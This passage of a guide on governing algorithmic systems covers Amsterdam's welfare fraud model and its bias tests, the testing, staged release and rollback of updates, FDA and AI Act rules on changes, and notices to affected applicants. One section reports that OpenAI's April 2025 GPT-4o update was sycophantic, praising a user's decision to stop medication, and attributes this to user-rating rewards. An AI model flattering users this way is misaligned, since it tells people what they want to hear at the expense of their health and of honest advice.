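Dutch applicants: 34.6% flagged × 39.6% of flags wrong = 13.7% wrongly flagged

Non-Dutch applicants: 53.0% flagged × 33.3% of flags wrong = 17.7% wrongly flagged

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measure the city chose for that purpose. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so judging the model by how often its flags were wrong would have shown unfairness to the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports points out that reducing one gap widens another when the groups differ in how often an application warrants investigation.

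The first bias test, in May 2022, also found that the model was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a justified investigation. The gap between nationalities nearly closed, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

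The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, while the city's register entry lists April to July. The model flagged too many people, was no better than caseworkers at identifying the right ones, and was now biased against women, Dutch nationals and applicants with children. The Pulitzer Center writes that a person also reviewed each application, which conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account that the model had replaced the old process.

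The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

The team had a statistical point. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 22 per cent more women than men. It would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one pilot in 13. A year of applications would have settled the question, but at the same rates the model would have wrongly flagged more than 1,000 people in that time.

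Oversight arguably worked in this case. The city measured the right things, published the results, let outsiders examine the model and stopped within months, at a cost of roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. By comparison, DUO used its risk profile for more than a decade.

Critics think the city should never have tried the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, called it "fundamentally a bad idea" despite the safeguards. De Zwart objected to judging people by data on others' past behaviour, and warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to groups such as migrant women. The Participation Council had raised its objections a year before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and later asked whether the money could have paid for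 more personal contact with residents.

The first reading is convincing about the pilot and the second about the decision to hold one. The Participation Council questioned whether checking everyone was proportionate. No bias test could have answered that, and the city needed to settle it before building anything. Both readings also leave out that Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city itself had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, criticised the decision for this reason. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

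### What keeps organisations from acting

Amsterdam built its own model, so it could switch it off without asking a supplier. The benefits office may find that only the provider can change the cut-off or retrain the score. It can still stop acting on flags. If it receives the scores and not just a list of names, it can also ignore the lower ones, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off. Lind, the contract manager, should make sure that the contract guarantees access to the scores.

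If the office has paid €300,000 for the score, a manager may also be reluctant to stop using it for fear of wasting the money. That money is gone either way, so only future costs and harms should count. A request for "a few more months" is harder to judge, because more data can be worth having. The office can ask the team to state in advance which result would end the extension, and how many people will probably face a needless investigation before that result is available.

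Unclear authority causes delay even when everyone agrees that something is wrong. Berg can stop using the score, but perhaps only the director can assign staff to manual selection, and only the legal department can approve letters to those affected. If each waits for the others, the score stays in use. The office can avoid this by suspending the score by default ten working days after a confirmed alarm, unless the director gives a signed reason to continue.

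Manual selection must also remain possible. If the office has moved all its selection staff to other jobs, switching off the score leaves nobody to select files. Having staff select some files by hand every month keeps them in practice and shows how well manual selection works.

Admitting a fault can also be risky for the organisation. Frimpong notes that a record naming the person responsible for a failure is the evidence most likely to be used against the organisation, and concludes that few organisations will keep one voluntarily. Frimpong recommends that buyers and regulators require these records, and that the law protect people who report faults in good faith, as it does in aviation.

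Some organisations deny the problem at first. When a user posted about harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying, then deleted the comment after an outcry. In the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, publicity often prompted organisations to act. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a child welfare model two weeks after an Associated Press story, four years into the pilot. These cases probably overstate the role of the press, because the researchers relied on public sources, which would rarely mention systems that organisations withdrew quietly.

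## Testing, approving and releasing a change

Suppose the benefits office has decided to fix the score by retraining it, and the provider delivers a new version. The office still has to find out whether the new version is better, and for whom. It runs the old and new versions on 1,000 closed files with known outcomes, chosen to include many difficult ones. A version gets a file right if it flags an application that contains an error or does not flag a correct one.

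| | Files | Old version right | Old mistakes repaired | New mistakes | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone parents | 150 | 105 (70%) | 5 | 30 | 80 (53%) |
| Other applicants | 850 | 595 (70%) | 105 | 30 | 670 (79%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 110 | 60 | 750 (75%) |

Lone parents make up 15 per cent of the files but account for half of the new version's new mistakes, and its accuracy for them is barely better than chance. A manager who read only the bottom row would miss this and approve the new version.

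### Updates that break people's habits

An update can also do harm by changing which mistakes staff need to look for. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the software on these patients, she doesn't check the predictions that are now wrong.

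To test this effect, the researchers had online workers play a game in which they labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an assistant that was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams of worker and assistant did better than with no update if the update only removed mistakes, but worse if it introduced new ones, even though the assistant was more accurate overall.

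The payments explain how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly which fifth of the objects to distrust earns 0.80 × 4, or 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose the new version's mistakes all fall among the objects she trusts. Until she notices, she earns

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

Nobody could become an expert at this game, because the correct labels were random. An investigator who knows the benefit rules might notice new mistakes sooner than the players did. But the players learned after every object whether they had been right, while an investigator may wait weeks to find out.

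Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the benefits office's test, compatibility is 640 ÷ 700, or 91 per cent, for all files, but 75 ÷ 105, or 71 per cent, for lone parents. The researchers also trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the models, but compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. Most real updates add proportionally less data, so they may change a model's results less.

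A provider can reduce new mistakes by adding a penalty for them during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The larger λ (lambda) is, the more closely the new version keeps to the old one's correct answers. In the experiments, a moderate penalty raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one made the new model noticeably less accurate. The office could ask its provider for such a version. It should also tell investigators which kinds of file the new version treats differently, so they don't have to learn this from their own mistakes.

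### Decline through a series of approved updates

The score can get worse over several updates even if the office tests each one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It occurs when each new drug has to be only about as good as the last one approved, so small losses add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines the same problem in software that detects disease.

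They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Starting from 80 per cent on both, the sequence would be:

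| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| First update | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Second update | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Tenth update | 73.75% | 73.75% |

Even if each update is acceptable compared with the one before, by the tenth the software can miss more ill patients and raise more false alarms about healthy ones than the original version did. This could happen without bad intent, for example if a manufacturer keeps simplifying its software to make it cheaper.

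Comparing each update with the original would stop this sequence at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But if early updates raise both measures to 90 per cent, later ones can lose nearly all of that gain and still beat the original. In a second simulation, where proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and improved, comparing only with the original allowed large swings in quality.

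Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. They also limit the total risk of bad approvals over a period, because a useless update is more likely to pass by luck when many are tested. If a provider proposes one useless update a month and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

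The stricter rules delay some good updates. In the second simulation, comparing only with the latest version gave the highest average accuracy, so this simpler rule may suit a provider whose updates are mostly good. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only if patients and data stay the same, which is often not the case when a system needs revising. The benefits office can partly allow for this by keeping every approved version and running them all on the same recent files. It should not compare old test results, because a version that did well under last year's benefit rules may do badly now.

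### From fixed tests to full release

A staged release limits how many people a new version affects before the office knows how well it works. The first stage is a fixed set of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The office can use the 1,000 closed files for these tests if the provider never sees them and so can't tune the score to them. It should add files from past complaints, and relabel or remove any files to which an old rule applied. It should also write down beforehand which results would rule out a release, such as a drop of more than 2 points for any group.

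In the second stage, silent running, the new version scores every incoming application but staff continue to act only on the old one. This can reveal technical faults and unexpected results, such as 320 flags a month instead of 200. It is less useful for measuring precision. Suppose each version flags 200 applications, 140 of them flagged by both, and investigators find errors in 62 of those 140. The office doesn't investigate the 60 applications that only the new version flagged. If none of them contains an error, the new version's precision is 31 per cent (62 ÷ 200), and if all of them do, it is 61 per cent (122 ÷ 200). Investigating the 60 would establish the precision, but would add needless investigations just to test the new version.

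The third stage is to use the new version for a randomly chosen share of applications. Investigators shouldn't know which version flagged a file, because they might read more carefully if they knew. As calculated earlier, the office needs 142 flagged cases to tell a precision of 30 per cent from the usual 40. If the new version handles half of all applications, it flags about 100 a month, so collecting 142 takes about six weeks. Investigators then need another six weeks or so to close the last files.

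The table compares different shares. Its last column assumes that precision has really fallen to 30 per cent and that the new version keeps running until the result is known.

| Share of applications | Flagged cases a month | Time until the result | Extra needless investigations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 8½ months | 17 |
| 50% | 100 | just under 3 months | 28 |
| 100% | 200 | 2 months | 42 |

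Collecting 142 cases leads to about 14 extra needless investigations whatever the share, so the main benefit of a smaller share is that fewer people are needlessly investigated while the office waits for files to close. Half seems a reasonable compromise. The office could still start with 10 per cent for a few weeks to catch gross failures. For example, if only 2 of the first 20 flagged files contained an error, something would almost certainly be wrong, because a result that low would happen less than once in 250 times at 40 per cent precision.

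The 142 cases are enough only if the office compares the new version with a fixed 40 per cent. If something else changes during the trial, such as the application form, the office should compare the two versions over the same weeks. Both results are then subject to chance, so the office needs about 280 flagged cases from each version, which takes nearly three months to collect. Neither comparison provides much information about lone parents, who account for only about 28 of the 142 cases. For small groups, the office has to rely more on the regression tests and keep counting after full release.

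Full release should depend on the results, not on a date in the project plan. The old version should remain ready for use for the first few months after release.

### Rehearsing the rollback

A rollback can fail even if the provider has kept the old version. Suppose the office adds a question about lodgers to its form for the new version to use, and changes the layout of its data at the same time. The old version may then be unable to read an application. The office should therefore practise the rollback before release. Someone returns a test copy to the old version, runs the 100 old applications through it, checks that the scores match the earlier ones, and records how long this takes.

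The office should also use the rehearsal to decide who can order a rollback at a weekend and what happens to people the new version has already flagged. If 60 investigations are still open when the office returns to the old version, it can rescore those files with the old version and have someone review any that the old version would not have flagged. Otherwise the office will keep acting on the withdrawn version's flags for several more weeks.

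Returning to the old version is safe only if that version was acceptable. If the office replaced it because its precision had fallen to 30 per cent, staff should fall back on manual selection and rehearse that too.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a final version from December 2024.

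Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and states whether they will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including when it would roll a change back.
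- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, including the risk of bias.

In the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the protocol includes test data that developers can't use for training, and pass marks set in advance. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This would stop the steady decline in the table above, but an update could still lose gains made by versions between those two, so Feng and colleagues compare each update with every approved version.

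A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, accepting input from new makes of scanner or camera, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. A significant change will usually need a new submission if it isn't in the plan or if the manufacturer makes it by a different method from the one in the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law, and the FDA may seize the device.

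One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it and update the instructions. The manufacturer might then discover that the software can also predict instability. Advertising this ability would require a new submission, even if sensitivity and false alarms were unchanged, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

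The FDA leaves the figures in this example open. Suppose the original device detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 2 points. If the new version detects 450 of 500 episodes, its sensitivity is also 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87.4 to 92.6, so the test can't rule out a fall below 88. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the interval starts at 88.1 and the new version passes. A manufacturer that plans too small a test may be unable to release a harmless update.

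In another example, a manufacturer has software that recommends ventilator settings. It retrains the software for a group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer. It needs a new submission even though the plan listed the retraining. This strictness makes it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. It also makes a plan little help with unexpected problems, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance how to repair a fault it hasn't foreseen.

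### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if it stays with the same deployer. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

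According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, if a system continues to learn while in use, changes to its algorithm and performance are not substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The FDA's approach is similar, but the agency reviews and authorises the manufacturer's plan. Under the AI Act, the provider of a benefits score does its own conformity assessment, so an authority might not examine the planned changes until something has gone wrong.

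CERRE uses a hiring system to show how hard it can be to classify a change. A retailer buys a system approved for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies.
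- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between groups.
- It changes the weights and lowers the cut-off through the supplier's own settings page.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that makes noticeably different predictions.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions. They matter to deployers because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all a provider's duties. The benefits office could face this question just by raising its cut-off. It should ask the provider to include a range of cut-offs and a retraining procedure in the first assessment. The provider has a reason to define both broadly, to avoid later assessments, but a plan that allows almost anything gives the office little assurance about any particular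 update. Even if a new assessment is needed, EU product guidance doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

The rule also applies to each system separately, although one system's output may be another's input. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's supplier recalibrates it in a planned update, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose it now rates 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk instead of 300. The other 100 get looser alarm thresholds, so the ward system may warn staff about them too late, although nobody has changed that system. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital can check for the problem by running last month's patient data through both programs before it accepts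 the update.

A limited release can raise legal questions. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It offers a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that aren't high-risk. An office that tries a new version on real applicants should therefore not assume that the testing exemption applies.

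### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it had praised a decision to stop taking medication and told one person that they were a divine messenger. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

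OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check on the update: automated tests of abilities and behaviour, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the positive user data than to the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

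A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured users' ratings more precisely, and those ratings can reward flattery. Training had a similar weakness, since the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but combining them may have caused the problem. The FDA's impact assessment covers such combined effects.

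OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Because the release had also been quick, the update reached everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT before OpenAI understood the problem. A slower release would have exposed fewer people if someone had been reading conversations as well as counting ratings.

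Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The results OpenAI published that October, described earlier, covered a related problem, users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. CERRE reports that by 2026 developers across the industry regularly tried new models on public comparison websites, in A/B tests and in private previews for selected business customers. The websites and A/B tests rely heavily on users' preferences,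 so they could miss sycophancy for the same reason OpenAI did. Business customers may be more likely to notice a pleasant but wrong answer, because they know the right answers in their own field.

The benefits office can test its own chatbot for sycophancy before accepting an update. It writes 200 questions about the rules, each in two forms that have the same correct answer. For example, one form asks neutrally whether an applicant must declare a lodger, and the other adds that the applicant is sure she doesn't have to. If the old version gives in to the applicant's mistaken belief in 6 of the 200 pairs and the new one does so in 24, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The office should then keep the old version, even if users prefer the new one.

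## Telling affected people about risks, decisions and changes

An applicant at the benefits office sees a letter asking for six months of bank statements, and perhaps a late payment, but never the tests, triggers and rollback plans. The office has four things to tell her, each useful at a different time.

| Message | When the office sends it | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
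| Expected risks | Before the score goes live | Future applicants and their advisers | Object to the plan or ask for safeguards |
| Notice that the office uses a score | With the application form, and again with a flag | Every applicant | Check the data, ask questions |
| Reasons, and how to contest them | With each decision | The person concerned | Challenge the decision |
| News of a fault or change | As soon as the office knows whose cases it affected | Those people first, then the public | Have the case reopened, claim losses |

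An office can easily send one of these notices and believe it has sent them all. A paragraph about "automated processing" in a privacy statement gives general notice, but someone whose rent is overdue can't learn from it why the score flagged her file or whom to call.

### Expected risks, before launch

The Council of Europe recommends that people be able to learn in advance how an algorithmic system will process their data, for what purpose and with what possible outcomes. The EU's binding rules require less. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that collects personal data must describe the "envisaged consequences" of automated decisions, but this duty clearly applies only when software decides without a human. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.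 They must send the results to the market surveillance authority but do not have to explain them to applicants.

Canada's federal government goes further. Before launch, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk give up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards give up to 75. A system with 90 risk points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it on Level III, "high impact". But if the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, it may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score:

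90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45 per cent of 169

The system is now at Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level II requires the department to give a plain-language notice wherever it deals with the public, and Level III also requires it to publish documentation about the system. A department with good safeguards can therefore tell the public less, even though people might want to read about those safeguards.

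The GDPR and the AI Act don't require an organisation to publish how many people it expects to treat wrongly. The benefits office has this figure from its tests, so it could announce before launch that the score will select about 200 of every 2,000 applicants for investigation and that about 120 of them will have made no error. Residents could then discuss whether that is acceptable while the office can still change its plans.

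### Notice that the office uses a score

Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This would cover the office's benefits fraud score, even though a person decides each case. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, as do the office's monitoring duties under the Act, so the Act doesn't yet require the office to mention the score. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 50 has applied since that date. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, so the office's chatbot must already identify itself.

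The GDPR applies now, but its strongest duties concern decisions "based solely on automated processing". The SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, from December 2023, makes it harder for the office to argue that investigators make the decisions. The court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender relies on it heavily. An office that investigates every flagged application without anyone first considering whether to do so is in a similar position, although a court would still have to find that an investigation affects people significantly enough. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it does not offer this as a legal interpretation.

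Canada's directive avoids this dispute. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies it to any score that an officer sees while making a decision, and counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision. The directive also covers pilots that affect real people. But it binds only federal departments, and the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits, is exempt. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department has changed them significantly.

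Public registers give notice to everyone at once. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, for example, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, its abandoned welfare model, lists the records the model used: home address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. An applicant could learn from this list which of her records to check for mistakes. The city also explains that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The entry includes an email address and links to a data protection assessment.

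She could not learn how often the model was wrong. The register entry contains no count of flagged or wrongly flagged applications, no results from the pilot and no reason for stopping it. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the model, yet the text still describes the pilot as under way and includes the claim that needless investigations become less common. Only the status "out of use" and an end date show that the pilot has ended. A register needs a field for results and someone responsible for filling it in.

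Canada published its first federal register of AI uses in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). From January to March 2026, the government asked the public how to improve it (Government of Canada, *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*). Even a good register reaches only people who already suspect there is something to look up, so an office that uses AI also needs to say so in its letters to the people affected.

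### Reasons, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered what she had already received sufficient.

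A second Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to the woman for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The agency claimed its method was a trade secret.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. People must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far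 different data would have changed the result. The credit agency in the case also had to explain why the score it sent the applicant differed from the one that led to her application being refused.

If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. Austria's general rule against access in these situations was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

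Suppose the benefits office flags applications with 70 points or more, and an applicant has 74. A mismatch between the address on her form and the one in the city register added 9 points, and an earlier benefit claim added 6. Without the mismatch she would have had 65 points, and without the earlier claim 68, so either change would have kept her below the cut-off. The office could follow the Court's suggestion by telling her this. It should mention both factors, because if it named only the earlier claim, which she can't change, she might never find out that the register has her old address.

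This right under the GDPR again applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this duty already applies. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the 2026 amendments postponed, so the general date of August 2026 should apply to it. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed part. An office that gives the explanation anyway avoids having to settle the question in court.

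The people whom the office investigates and then clears have the weakest claim to an explanation. The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires a personal explanation for higher-impact systems when a decision denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. Someone who gets her money six weeks late, after an investigation that found nothing, may fall outside that rule. To rely on Article 86, she would have to argue that there was an adverse effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights. At the benefits office, 120 people a month are in this position.

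An explanation is of little use to people who have no way to act on it. The Council of Europe asks that people have an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a decision made without automation, and adds that they can't waive this right. In practice, the office should have someone other than the original investigator do the review and decide before looking at the score.

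### News of a fault or a change

The legal duties to inform people are weakest for faults and changes in a system. Under the AI Act, providers must report faults to deployers and authorities, but the Act contains no general duty to tell the people whose cases were affected. The GDPR requires organisations to notify people of serious data breaches, such as a leak of bank details, but a score that uses outdated addresses isn't necessarily such a breach. In Canada, departments must update and republish the impact assessment when a system's functions or scope change, but this doesn't require them to write to the people affected.

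The office therefore needs its own rule. If a fault may have changed what happened to someone, the office should write to that person. If a new version works differently but has harmed nobody, a dated entry on the website is enough, because people who got a letter about every update would soon start throwing the letters away.

Suppose the import from the city registry fails for two weeks, and the office finds that the score flagged 31 people only because it used an old address. The office should send each of them a letter giving the dates, the mistake and what it has already done, such as closing the investigation, paying what it owes and removing the flag. The letter should also explain how to claim for costs such as a bank charge after a late payment. A vague apology for "technical difficulties" would leave recipients wondering whether they were still under suspicion.

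### Numbers that people understand

The office's analyst might describe the score by writing that it has a precision of 0.40 and wrongly flags 6 per cent of applicants. Both figures are correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the other 94 per cent of flags are right. The 6 per cent is a share of everyone who applies:

Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants: 120 ÷ 2,000 = 6 per cent

Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged: 120 ÷ 200 = 60 per cent

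Someone who receives an investigation letter needs the second figure. The office should write that about 60 of every 100 people investigated because of the score have made no error.

Experts also confuse such figures. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors answered correctly in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 per cent when given counts of people. Most later results are more modest. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles and found success rates of about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with counts. Since about three-quarters of people still failed with counts, the office should do the calculation itself and print the result.

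For a single figure, counts may be no better than percentages. Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz (2011) showed nearly 3,000 American adults simple tables of a drug's benefits and harms, and people understood percentages slightly better. The two findings are compatible, because counts mainly help readers who would otherwise have to combine several percentages. "60 per cent of the people we investigate" would probably work about as well as "60 of every 100", and naming the group matters more than the choice between them.

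When a risk is given as a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, people supply their own interpretation. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. Most people in New York chose this meaning, but people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time.

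Relative figures make changes look bigger than absolute figures do. A provider might advertise that a new version cuts needless investigations by a quarter, which for an applicant means that the risk falls from 60 in 1,000 to 45 in 1,000. Elie Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of ways to present risks and found that people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but judged the relative ones larger and found them more persuasive. The office should give the absolute risk before and after the change, with the same denominator, so that readers don't have to compare 6 in 100 with 45 in 1,000.

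Benefits and harms also need to be presented in the same way. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) described the results of two lung cancer treatments as either the share of patients who survived or the share who died. When people read the survival figures, 18 per cent chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the death figures. The office would create a similar problem by announcing that the score finds 80 errors a month but wrongly flags "only 6 per cent". It would be fairer to say that 80 of the 200 people investigated each month have made an error and 120 have not.

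### What experiments on explanations have found

Longer explanations aren't necessarily better. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course whose grades came from software that adjusted their classmates' marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they received a short explanation of the procedure. Those who also received the raw marks and details of the calculation trusted it less than those who received only the short explanation.

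Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, though, because someone who received a wrong decision ought to trust it less after reading the reasons. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly, in experiments with 3,800 people who used a model to estimate the prices of flats. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This supports the Court's view that a formula is not an explanation, although the participants were using the model and had nothing at stake in its decisions.

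There may also be no best style of explanation. In three experiments by Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018), style affected how fair people found an automated decision mainly when they saw several styles side by side. Applicants normally see only one, so the office has more to gain from testing its own letter than from searching for the best style.

### Rewriting and testing the notice

The table gives some technical sentences and versions that an applicant could use.

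| Technical sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| The model has a precision of 0.40. | Of every 100 people investigated because of the score, about 60 have made no error. |
| Your application was subject to algorithmic decision support. | A computer score chose your application for checking. A person will decide the result. |
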